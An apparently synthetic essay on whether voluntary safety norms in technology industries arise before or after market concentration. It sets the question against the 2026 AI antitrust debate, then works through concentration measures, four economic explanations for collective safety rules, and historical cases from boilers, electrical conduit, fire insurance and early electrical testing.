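# Do safety norms in technology industries emerge before or after market concentration?

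## What counts as a safety norm and as concentration, and how to tell which came first

A safety norm is a rule about preventing harm that customers, insurers, officials or fellow firms expect the companies in an industry to follow, whether or not the law requires it. Companies have often written such rules themselves. Engineering societies publish codes for boilers, private laboratories test and label electrical goods, trade associations write codes of conduct, and AI developers publish promises about how they will test their models. A voluntary safety institution is any body, code or certification scheme that firms set up or join, without being required to by law, to define or enforce safety norms.

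Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, capacity or other key resource. Knowing whether voluntary safety institutions in a technology industry appeared while many firms still competed, or only after a few had come to dominate, helps show what the institutions were for. In a young and crowded industry, a shared rule can help the whole industry expand by winning over customers, insurers or governments who would otherwise stay away. Such a rule is a growth-enabling norm. Once a few firms dominate, they may favour a rule mainly because newcomers will struggle to meet it. A rule that protects incumbents (established firms) from rivals is a case of entrenchment, whether or not anyone intended it.

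This is currently disputed in AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an exemption from the antitrust laws, which normally stop competitors from agreeing on such things. He warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice. A week after Amodei's call, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His predecessor, Lina Khan, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven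 failure" (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*). Ferguson fears that regulation would protect the companies requesting it from competition, while Khan expects companies' own rules to fail.

### One rule, two uses

A rule's wording does not show whether it is being used for safety or to protect a dominant firm. Paragraph HG-605 of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code required every heating boiler to have an automatic cutoff that stopped the fuel when the water ran low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades when a newcomer, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a time delay and, in early 1971, won an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this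 part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned an inquiry to ASME about whether a device like Hydrolevel's complied. The chairman wrote the reply himself, and it went out on ASME stationery and in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used this interpretation of the existing rule to discourage customers from buying it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under the antitrust laws.

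Motives can also be mixed. The National Fire Protection Association is a private body whose National Electrical Code many states and cities adopt into law almost unchanged. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit sold until then was steel. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the country's largest maker of steel conduit and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and paid more than $100,000 for their expenses. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and when to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

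Still, there was a scientific basis for worrying that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires. The jury that found the steel maker liable also found that it had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. So a rule may entrench a firm that sincerely believes in the danger, and the firm's commercial interest in the rule does not show that it invented the danger. The Court thought that standards written by private associations pose a serious risk to competition, but that they can also help competition considerably if experts decide on the merits and the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

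### Measuring concentration

Economists have two common yardsticks. The four-firm share adds up the market shares of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares the percentage share of every firm in the market and adds up the squares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the four-firm share is 100 per cent and the HHI is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

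Ten firms with 10 per cent of the market each give a four-firm share of 40 per cent and an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000. The Department of Justice explains in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* that the index approaches zero when a market has many small firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. According to the section on *Concentration and Market Shares* in an older edition of the US merger guidelines, the HHI, unlike the four-firm share, reflects both how the top four firms divide the market among themselves and what the market looks like below them. Some invented markets show the difference.

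| Market shares (per cent) | Four-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firms at 10 | 40% | 1,000 |
| 30, 15, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 | 75% | 1,800 |
| Five firms at 20 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Four firms at 25 | 100% | 2,500 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100% | 3,000 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 7,300 |

The last three markets have the same four-firm share, but one has an HHI close to that of a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, so an HHI of 3,000 corresponds to a little over three firms.

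Under the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in December 2023, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. A market of five equal firms (2,000) is above that threshold and a market of six (1,667) is below it, as the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* illustrates. The seven-firm market in the table, which comes from ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024), has an HHI of exactly 1,800. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, since (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. The Minneapolis Fed's *A Widget Example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* works through a merger of two of ten equal firms, which raises the HHI by 200 to 1,200. If a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800, the agencies presume that it harms competition unless the firms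 can show otherwise. After a change of government, Ferguson's *Merger Guidelines* (2025) told FTC staff that the guidelines remained in effect.

The threshold for a "highly concentrated" market is a convention. The 1982 guidelines, the first to use the HHI, set it at 1,800. The agencies raised it in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023, so a market could have stopped being "highly concentrated" in 2010 and become so again in 2023 with no change in market shares. Older industries pose a more basic problem because full lists of market shares seldom survive. The fallback is to count the significant competitors, as the agencies do when shares are hard to measure.

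Both measures also depend on how the market is defined. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a federal judge ruled in November 2025 that the agency had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly in social media. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the FTC appealed in January 2026. Since a trial court and a competition agency disagreed about whether such a well-documented company is dominant, some caution seems right when judging concentration in markets from a century ago.

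### Dating the norm and dating the concentration

A trade association may announce a safety rule a decade before most firms adopt it, and another decade may pass before anyone loses business for breaking it. The year an institution was founded is often a poor substitute for these dates. Engineers founded ASME in 1880, a year with 159 boiler explosions in the United States, but ASME, in *The True Harnessing of Steam*, treats as legend the story that they came together expressly to deal with unsafe boilers. Its founding may therefore not mark the start of American boiler safety norms.

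Norms can also change from voluntary to mandatory. ASME's codes are only advisory, but by 1982, 46 states had adopted its boiler code into law, so boiler makers in those states had to follow it. A claim that a norm came "before" concentration is unclear unless we know which of these dates is meant.

Concentration is also hard to define, because it can occur at different points in the same industry. Hundreds of manufacturers may depend on one patent holder, and many producers may have to sell through a few distributors or buy an essential input from two or three suppliers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a single boiler component, but we can't infer from this how many firms made boilers. Incumbents can entrench a technology as well as a firm, which the usual measures of concentration would miss. In the conduit vote, the steel makers were separate companies that sold the same kind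 of product, but they had a common interest in keeping plastic out. The HHI for conduit makers might have been low enough on the day of the vote to suggest a competitive market.

The meaning of "safety" has also varied between industries. For boiler makers and drug makers it referred to bodily harm, such as injuries from explosions or poisoning, while film studios wrote their codes to prevent moral harm to audiences. Outsiders can check the results of a boiler rule by counting explosions before and after it. They have no comparable count for moral harm, so the people who define that harm have more room to define it in a way that suits them.

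### Five questions for every case

With those difficulties in view, five questions make the industries comparable:

1. When did the norm begin, taking announcement, adoption and enforcement separately?
2. How did the market stand at that time, at each point where a few firms could control it?
3. Who asked for the norm first: the firms themselves, or insurers, customers, professional bodies, campaigners or governments?
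4. Who bore its cost?
5. What became of the norm when the market changed?

The first two questions establish the order of events, but a norm may precede concentration because it caused it, for instance by imposing costs on small firms that large ones can easily absorb. It therefore also matters who asked for the norm and who paid for it. If insurers demanded a rule and the largest manufacturers resisted it, entrenchment is an unlikely explanation even in a concentrated market. Suspicion is reasonable, even where dozens of firms still compete, if the largest firm proposed the rule and a new entrant bore most of the cost. The fifth question tests the norm under different conditions, since a rule whose only use was to shut out rivals should lose its backers when rivals enter anyway.

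In the conduit case, the effort to keep plastic out of the code began in 1980, when plastic conduit threatened a trade that was almost entirely steel. The steel interests organised and paid for the opposition. The cost fell on the plastic maker, whose lost profits the jury put at $3.8 million before the trebling that antitrust law requires. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. All of this fits entrenchment, but the reason for the approvals is unclear. The association may have changed its mind because of the evidence about fumes, because of the ongoing lawsuit, or both.

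### How the cases come to notice

Few cases are available for answering these questions. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for cases in which private actors had coordinated to reduce a technology's risks with little involvement from governments or standards bodies. Loke searched the internet and the literature, asked colleagues, and found 20 leads, then spent an hour or two on each and scored it for resemblance to AI development. Six were both similar enough and well enough documented, many of them from biotechnology. Loke describes the scores as highly subjective, and suspects that looking for distinct efforts meant missing industries where self-governance developed gradually. The definition used here admits more cases because it includes standards bodies and rules that plainly serve profit, but it does not remove that bias.

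That bias comes from how cases are recorded. An industry gets noticed because its firms formed an institution that kept minutes, published codes and commissioned histories of itself. Industries whose firms discussed a common safety rule and gave up have left much less behind, and those where nobody raised the matter have left nothing. To show that competition encourages safety norms, one would need to know how many competitive industries never produced one, and a list of successes doesn't include them. There is also a base-rate problem, because if most industries start out crowded and consolidate later, an early norm will usually precede concentration, whatever its purpose.

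The evidence for entrenchment is also skewed. The boiler and conduit cases are well documented because a smaller rival had the money and evidence to take a lawsuit to the Supreme Court, and because the conduct was crude. In the boiler case, an official drafted a ruling against a colleague's competitor, and in the conduit case, recruited voters packed a hall. A dominant firm that simply argued well in committee for an expensive test would have left no such record. Court records therefore capture the worst abuses but miss subtler ones, while institutional histories probably make safety norms look more public-spirited than they were.

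## Why firms adopt safety rules together, and what each explanation predicts

Competing firms seldom agree to spend money for no return, and economists and sociologists have offered four main explanations for why they adopt safety rules together. Firms may want to win public acceptance for a new industry, protect a reputation they share, head off a government rule, or burden their competitors. Each explanation predicts something different about when a rule will appear and who will fight it.

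### Gaining acceptance for a new industry

*Fools Rush In* (Aldrich and Fiol, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy that an industry can lack. It lacks cognitive legitimacy while people do not yet take its kind of product for granted, and sociopolitical legitimacy while they doubt that it conforms to accepted principles and rules. For example, a company that wants to sell hydrogen as a car fuel has to explain the product to drivers and convince fire marshals that the filling station is safe.

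One founder can do little alone to win trust, since a customer who distrusts the product distrusts everyone who sells it. Aldrich and Fiol therefore expected industries to win approval faster when their founders organise, for instance through trade associations and joint lobbying. Such a group can offer a common safety standard. ASME, whose boiler code featured in the Hydrolevel case, was already working on standards for hydrogen pipelines in 2007, when hydrogen had hardly any market as a fuel.

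If this is the motive, firms should adopt the norm early, while they are many and small, and most of them should be able to afford it, because a rule that drove out half the industry would defeat its purpose. Aldrich and Fiol called their argument speculative, partly because nobody had systematically studied industries that failed.

Some evidence comes from American independent power producers, which generate electricity in competition with established utilities. Sine and Tolbert, in *Risky Business?*, found that state trade associations increased the number of new firms, as the legitimacy argument would suggest, but helped firms using established technologies more than those using novel ones. So an association can help an industry grow while favoring the technology its members already use, much as the steel conduit makers tried to do.

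### Protecting a shared reputation

Firms in a mature industry may have the opposite worry, that the public will stop trusting them. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes an industry's reputation as an intangible commons, a resource that all its firms draw on and any of them can damage. The business scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett traced this to outsiders' difficulty in telling firms apart. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, by v. Engelhardt and Maurer, summarises the argument: nobody may be able to trace pollution to a particular plant, or a regulator may find it cheaper to regulate the whole industry than to establish blame. Rules written after a scandal also tend to be unusually burdensome, so careful firms have reason to fear that a careless one will cause a scandal.

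But a rival's trouble sometimes helps other firms. When some American states prohibited alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states. The number of breweries in a state fell only when many of its neighbours had prohibited alcohol, apparently because brewing had lost legitimacy. A firm will pay to protect its industry's shared reputation only if it expects the damage to spread.

Even then, a firm may prefer that others pay. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem of collective action famous in the 1960s, and it depends on firms' market shares. Suppose that an accident has a 25 per cent chance of happening and would cost an industry $10 billion, which its firms would bear in proportion to their market shares. Any firm can run a safety programme for $100 million, and each programme cuts the chance of an accident by five percentage points.

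A single programme saves the industry 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million in expected losses, five times its cost. But a firm with market share *s* receives only *s* × $500 million of that. It will act alone only if

*s* × $500 million > $100 million, or *s* > 20 per cent.

If an industry has ten equal firms, each would have to spend $100 million to save itself $50 million, so none does. If it has four equal firms, the same spending saves each firm $125 million, so all four spend the money.

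| Market shares (per cent) | HHI | Firms that act alone | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms at 10 | 1,000 | None | 25% |
| Four firms at 25 | 2,500 | Four | 5% |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | Two | 15% |

The last market has the highest HHI but ends up with a higher risk than the market of four equal firms. Its third firm would only break even on a programme and its fourth would lose money, so only the two leaders run one. In this example, risk depends on how many firms are big enough to gain from running a programme on their own, which the HHI measures only roughly.

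Ten equal firms could still do better by agreement. If they jointly paid for five programmes, they would eliminate the risk, and each would spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $250 million. But each firm would gain by secretly withholding its share. The industry would then be half a programme short, which would raise the risk by 2.5 points and that firm's own expected losses by $25 million, leaving it $25 million better off than if it had paid. The agreement therefore needs inspections and some penalty, such as expulsion, higher insurance premiums or the loss of a big customer.

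Many voluntary codes have lacked an independent enforcer. V. Engelhardt and Maurer report that most empirical studies found little or no measurable effect from the older kind of private standard, in which firms policed themselves or paid their own auditors. The best-known example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. V. Engelhardt and Maurer expect better results when large customers enforce a standard on their suppliers, because a customer who inspects goods for its own protection has no reason to overlook cheating.

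The reputation argument predicts that interest in a norm will rise after an accident or scandal, and that firms will then provide real safety more readily if a few of them are large, or if insurers or customers can punish those that cheat. This weakens the case for treating norms that appear after concentration as suspicious, because firms in a crowded industry may want a norm for decades but be unable to sustain one until the industry consolidates.

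### Heading off the government

Firms may also adopt their own rule because they expect the law to impose a worse one. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000 in stages. Firms first decide how far to restrain themselves. Consumers or campaigners then decide whether organising for a law is worth the expense. If they do organise, both sides try to influence what the law says.

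Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the campaigners and organising for it would cost them 60. If the firms do nothing, the campaigners organise and gain 40 overall. If the firms adopt a voluntary rule worth slightly more than 40 to the campaigners, a law would add less than 60, so they don't organise. They are no worse off than if they had organised, and the firms are better off as long as the voluntary rule costs them less than the law would have.

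Firms have to concede more when the other side can organise more easily. If organising cost 90, a voluntary rule worth just over 10 would be enough. Consistent with this, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that toxic chemical emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. However, membership measures the threat only indirectly, and states with many conservationists probably differ in other ways too.

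If firms adopt safety rules to head off legislation, the timing should depend mainly on politics. Rules should appear when legislation looks likely, however many firms the industry has, and firms should weaken or abandon them when the threat recedes. Market structure still matters somewhat, because a code that prevents a law also protects firms that never signed it. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, as in Olson's collective action problem.

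Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, argues that officials seldom coerce an industry into regulating itself unless they care so much about the issue that they leave firms little discretion. A code written under such pressure reflects the government's preferences more than the industry's.

### Raising rivals' costs

In the entrenchment explanation, firms want the rule because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Oliver Williamson gave an early example in 1968, drawn from litigation over the American coal industry. An industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for every mine, but it raised them more for small mines, which relied more on labour than the large mechanised ones.

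*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) generalised the idea. Driving a rival out by cutting prices means losing money now in the hope of higher profits later. Raising the rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which lets the dominant firm charge more or sell more. The paper's examples include mandatory product standards, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted them.

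Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, which take that price as given. Suppose that a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The fringe cuts back, and customers who would have bought from it turn to the dominant firm. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

(rise in the fringe's marginal cost) × 1 / [1 + *e* / ((1 − *m*) × *f*)].

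Here *m* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* measures how strongly customers cut purchases when the price rises, and *f* measures how strongly the fringe's output responds to price. The rule is profitable for the dominant firm if its own average cost rises by less than the price. It could gain even more by adjusting its output.

If *m* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5 and *f* = 1, a rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by about $4.44. The dominant firm therefore gains if the rule costs it less than that per unit. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, the price would rise by the full $10.

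The formula also implies that the temptation to misuse a rule in this way should be strongest when a leading firm still has substantial rivals. In a market of 100 units, that $10 rule is worth about $267 to a dominant firm with a 60 per cent share, before its own compliance costs. With the other numbers unchanged, it is worth $218 to a firm with 40 per cent, $229 to one with 80 per cent and only $86 to one with 95 per cent. A near-monopolist has few competitors left whose costs are worth raising, although a monopolist may also like costly rules because they keep newcomers out.

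Fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells, matter more for newcomers. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. Suppose a norm requires every firm to run a testing programme costing $100 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 50 per cent for a firm with revenue of $200 million, which almost no business could survive. The programme doesn't change the cost of making one more unit, so it has little effect on prices until the small firm leaves or a would-be entrant gives up.

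Incumbents can also get the state to impose the cost. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Part of his reasoning, taken from Olson, was that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large number of consumers who each lose a little (ProMarket, 2021).

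Critics have said that Stigler overclaimed when he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". His own evidence also complicates the idea that big firms get the rules they want. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so a rule that passes through politics may favour them more than one the industry writes for itself. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, similarly concludes that an industry regulating itself knows more than a government would but is far more likely to protect its incumbents.

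Rules that protect incumbents usually have sincere supporters too. Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations. He expected businesses to oppose the costly ones, but found that industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they remove competition on Sundays. Officials are also content because the laws are easy to administer.

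Yandle saw such a rule as a bargain between interests, so he expected it to last until something changed its value to them, such as a new technology, a shift in population or costs, or better public information about who was paying. He thought microwave and satellite links had changed the value of the American telephone monopoly in this way.

### Why concentration hides the motive

Concentration therefore makes it easier for firms both to provide safety and to exclude competitors. The four firms in the Olson example pay for real safety because each is large enough to gain from it, and the $10 billion firm is large enough to afford a rule that ruins its small rival. The same programme could do both. If a norm appears soon after an industry consolidates, we can't tell from its timing alone whether the big firms had become able to provide safety or had found a way to exclude competitors.

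Maurer's case studies include the dolphin-safe tuna standard. In the 1980s newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins. Star-Kist, the largest processor, worked out a dolphin-safe standard with the campaign group Earth Island and refused to buy tuna that didn't meet it. Its two main competitors followed almost immediately, and together the three held 84 per cent of American canned tuna sales. By 2007 fishing was killing about 3,000 dolphins a year worldwide, down from 80,000. Twenty years after the scheme began, 471 companies in 67 countries had joined it.

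European supermarkets used similar power over their suppliers after the mad cow disease scandals of the 1990s. Their food safety standards responded to a real public fear, and small suppliers relied too heavily on the supermarkets to refuse the standards. These rules were burdensome enough to drive many small farmers out of business. The supermarkets had little to gain from this, since they did not compete with the farmers and generally benefit from having more suppliers. The harm was probably a side effect of compliance costs that were as high for small farms as for large ones.

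The exclusion of small firms is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it, since even rules with clear benefits can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises an example from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug makers must prove their products safe and effective, a requirement that large established firms can handle far better than small innovators.

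### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The four explanations do differ in their other predictions.

| Motive | When the norm should appear | Who should resist it | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a new industry | Early, with many small firms | Firms whose products or methods the standard leaves out | Public acceptance, which makes the standard less necessary |
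| Shared reputation | After an accident or scandal, and more easily with a few large firms | Firms that would rather let others pay | Fading memory of the accident |
| Threat of regulation | When a law looks likely | Campaigners who want the law instead | A retreat by the government |
| Raising rivals' costs | When a leading firm faces substantial or growing rivals | Small rivals and would-be entrants | Rivals who manage to comply, or a change in technology |

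Who lobbied for the rule and who opposed it are usually the easiest of these facts to find, but they are not always easy to interpret. A small firm may oppose a norm because it would put the firm out of business, or because the firm has been benefiting from other firms' caution without being cautious itself, and it will complain of unfairness in both cases. Silence from small firms is more informative, and if they supported a rule that cost them proportionally more than it cost the leaders, they probably believed it would bring in customers.

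Whether a rule's cost grows with sales helps separate the two kinds of complaint. A fee or duty that grows with sales puts a small firm at no particular disadvantage, but a fixed cost does. It then matters whether a cheaper test would have given nearly the same protection, and whether anyone proposed one. An incumbent's opposition to a cheaper test with the same results is hard to defend. If no cheaper test exists, the large firm's advantage may simply be a consequence of guarding against the danger.

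Membership rules matter too, beyond the formal right to join. According to Maurer, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, adopted voting rules that made timber producers a permanent minority. A club can also shut competitors out of decisions by admitting them and then outvoting them. In each case, we need to know whether a newcomer could join on the same terms as the founders and have some influence over the rules.

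A fall in harm after a rule is adopted, as in the dolphin figures, is good evidence that the rule had an effect, provided the harm wasn't already falling. It is weaker evidence about motive, since a rule can save lives and still protect its sponsors. If the harm didn't fall and the leading firms defended the rule anyway, there is much more reason to suspect that it was meant to protect them.

### A statistical test from fire insurance

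Few statistical studies compare these explanations. One of the more careful ones, Schneiberg and Bartley's *Regulating American Industries* (2001), tests whether firms got the regulation they wanted, though it is about prices rather than safety. Schneiberg and Bartley observe that regulation of American industries, from railways and telephones to drugs and banking, arose amid economic concentration and in response to firms' attempts to control their markets privately. They doubt that this means the firms were behind the regulation.

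Schneiberg and Bartley chose fire insurance because each state regulated it separately. Insurers formed more than 1,000 price agreements, rating bodies and data pools between 1865 and 1920. From 1909, states began passing laws that let insurers set rates together but gave an official some power over the result. Schneiberg and Bartley estimated what made a state more likely to pass such a law in a given legislative session, using 398 observations from 48 states between 1906 and 1930.

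Capture theory is the view that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few similar firms can run a cartel by themselves, but numerous, dissimilar firms cheat on one another and need the state to enforce their agreement. Compulsory rules should therefore come more often from crowded industries than from concentrated ones. Schneiberg and Bartley found some support for this when they considered market conditions alone. States with more insurance agents and a more even mix of company types were more likely to regulate.

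The support disappeared once the model included politics and institutions. Regulation was then more likely where small manufacturers, who bought insurance, made up a larger share of businesses. It was also more likely where legislators had investigated the insurers or banned their price agreements. In a version that left out customers' strength, an investigation multiplied the odds of a law by 4.5 and a ban by 3.2. Apparently the customers' anger mattered more than the insurers' difficulties in running a cartel.

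Sixteen of the 34 states that eventually regulated gave officials broad control over rates, and the rest only let officials correct unfair discrimination between customers. Small businesses and farmers seem to have driven the strong laws, while the weak ones had more to do with the mix of companies in the market. New York, where the largest insurers were based, passed the first weak law after company officials had warned its legislators about the tougher laws in Texas and Kansas. The insurers defeated a proposal for full control in 1911 and dropped their opposition only in 1921. This is close to what Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model would predict, except that the insurers' concession was itself a law.

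The study is limited evidence about safety norms. It is based on only 33 laws, and it measures crowding by the number of agents, so it doesn't directly test the effect of concentration among insurers. Still, given its findings, it is risky to infer that big business wanted regulation just because regulation followed big business.

### When one institution changes its purpose

Firms' motive for supporting a shared institution can also change. Manhattan's commercial banks founded the New York Clearing House in 1853 to settle their debts to one another in one place. During panics, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money, members could borrow from it against their assets and keep their cash for depositors. Bank runs are a clear example of shared reputation, because people who see one bank fail start to doubt the others.

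In a 2013 study of the Clearing House from its founding to 1913, Lori Yue, Jiao Luo and Paul Ingram found that the association was founded for coordination and mutual protection, but that around the turn of the twentieth century large elite banks came to use it against rivals outside it. The elite banks denied other institutions equal access to the emergency loans. Some of those outsiders failed, panic spread from them to the members, and the crises grew beyond the Clearing House's control.

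A study of the Clearing House in the 1850s would have found that it enabled growth, while a study in 1907 would have found that it entrenched incumbents. Its history also suggests that leading firms have a reason not to exclude others, since the large banks suffered from the failures they had allowed. That reason depends on harm spreading from outsiders to insiders. Where customers can easily tell one firm's product from another's, the leading firms could keep rivals out of a safety scheme without suffering such harm.

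## Boilers, electrical goods, cars and aircraft, 1866 to 1926

### Inspection as part of an insurance policy

Many American factory owners in the 1860s regarded boiler explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two. In Hartford, Connecticut, members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club thought inspections would make boilers safer and insurance would give owners a reason to accept the inspections. On 30 June 1866 some members founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now known as HSB.

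An owner who wanted boiler insurance had to admit the insurer's inspectors, and the insurer had to pay if they missed something, so it had a financial reason to enforce inspection. According to the actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, inspecting boilers lowers claims as a share of premiums, while an insurer that cuts back on inspection risks a disproportionate rise in claims.

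By April 1869 the company had about 2,500 boilers under its care, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. In 1888 the insurer drew up specifications for building boilers, the Hartford Standards, which became the makers' first common rule when the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later (dates from Brennan, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*).

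Boilers kept exploding. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published the company's records for 1880, which show 170 explosions, slightly more than ASME's count, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook's history of boiler regulation in California, reports 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year by the early 1900s. The number of boilers had also grown, so the higher toll doesn't show that inspection failed.

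The insurer's figures are more encouraging. Its inspectors found about 16 dangerous defects per 100 internal inspections between 1866 and 1920, but only about 6 per 100 in 1920 alone. These figures cover only insured boilers, whose owners were probably more careful than most.

### One boiler code for many states

In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. The state set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. (Another ASME history says that ASME assembled the board.) Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own codes, and a boiler legal in one state could be illegal in the next. The chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society recalled seeing a boiler with 22 official stamps on it.

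Boiler makers therefore had a commercial reason to want a single strict code. Edward Meier, who proposed one in 1911, was president of both ASME and the Heine Boiler Company, but ASME chose a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board to chair the code committee. Two boiler makers sat on the committee with an insurance engineer, two professors and a steel producer. ASME published the code in 1915.

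Some manufacturers objected to the ASME code's limits on steam pressure. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler making, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company and others. Makers in the western states feared that eastern firms would take over their market. California adopted the code anyway, from January 1917, and its largest manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, at 30 per cent lower cost. Cook offers this as proof that the fear was mistaken. But the example covers only the state's largest firm, during a period that included a war, so it is weak evidence of how smaller makers fared.

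Better evidence comes from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which state and city officials formed in 1919 to enforce the code uniformly. In 1924 it had 75 registered manufacturers. Its original filing fee ranged from 25 cents for the smallest boilers to $3 for the largest. This part of the cost rose with sales, so it gave large firms no special advantage. Brennan places the consolidation of boiler companies in the 1980s, some seventy years after the code, so the code seems unlikely to have caused it.

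The Hartford insurance company may have gained more than any manufacturer. It had a seat on both committees that drafted California's rules, which excused boilers from state inspection if an insurance company inspected them. Another insurer, Fidelity & Casualty of New York, also sat on the Los Angeles committee, so Hartford had competition for the business.

It is uncertain how many lives the code saved. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler, pressure vessel accidents up 24 percent in 2000* (2001) reported that accidents involving boilers and other pressure vessels killed 14 people in 2000. Before the code, boilers alone killed hundreds each year. But in the intervening decades manufacturers also introduced welded drums, X-ray examination of the welds and automatic flame controls.

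The earlier case of steamboats shows why the trend before a rule matters. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compiles nineteenth-century figures on steamboat explosions, deaths and traffic. A federal law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, while one of 1838 had no such effect. But steamboat boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and factory boilers may also have been improving before 1915.

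### Why fire insurers paid for a laboratory

Electricity was a newer danger for insurers. For the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893, Chicago's builders ran miles of wiring through buildings of plaster and jute, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They called in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and insured the fairgrounds partly because of his inspections.

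Merrill had already urged his employers, Boston's fire insurers, to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they refused. After the fair, equipment makers began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe. In 1894, with money from fire insurers and some of the manufacturers, he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its authorised history is *Engineering Progress* (2016).

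Insurers paid for fires that faulty goods caused. No single insurer could easily examine every new socket and switch, but one laboratory could do it for all of them. Their trade body, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, soon began helping to fund the laboratory, which spread the expense over hundreds of companies. In 1895 Merrill's staff ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

To apply, a manufacturer sent a description of the device, and the laboratory decided how many samples it needed. By 1916 the average test took a month. Expert councils, which included many prominent insurance men, reviewed the findings. The laboratory sent favourable reports to its branches and to subscribing insurers. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and about half did.

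A firm could still submit a good sample and then sell something worse. To prevent this, Merrill introduced a label in 1906 that a maker could use only if inspectors also checked its goods at the factory. The laboratory issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

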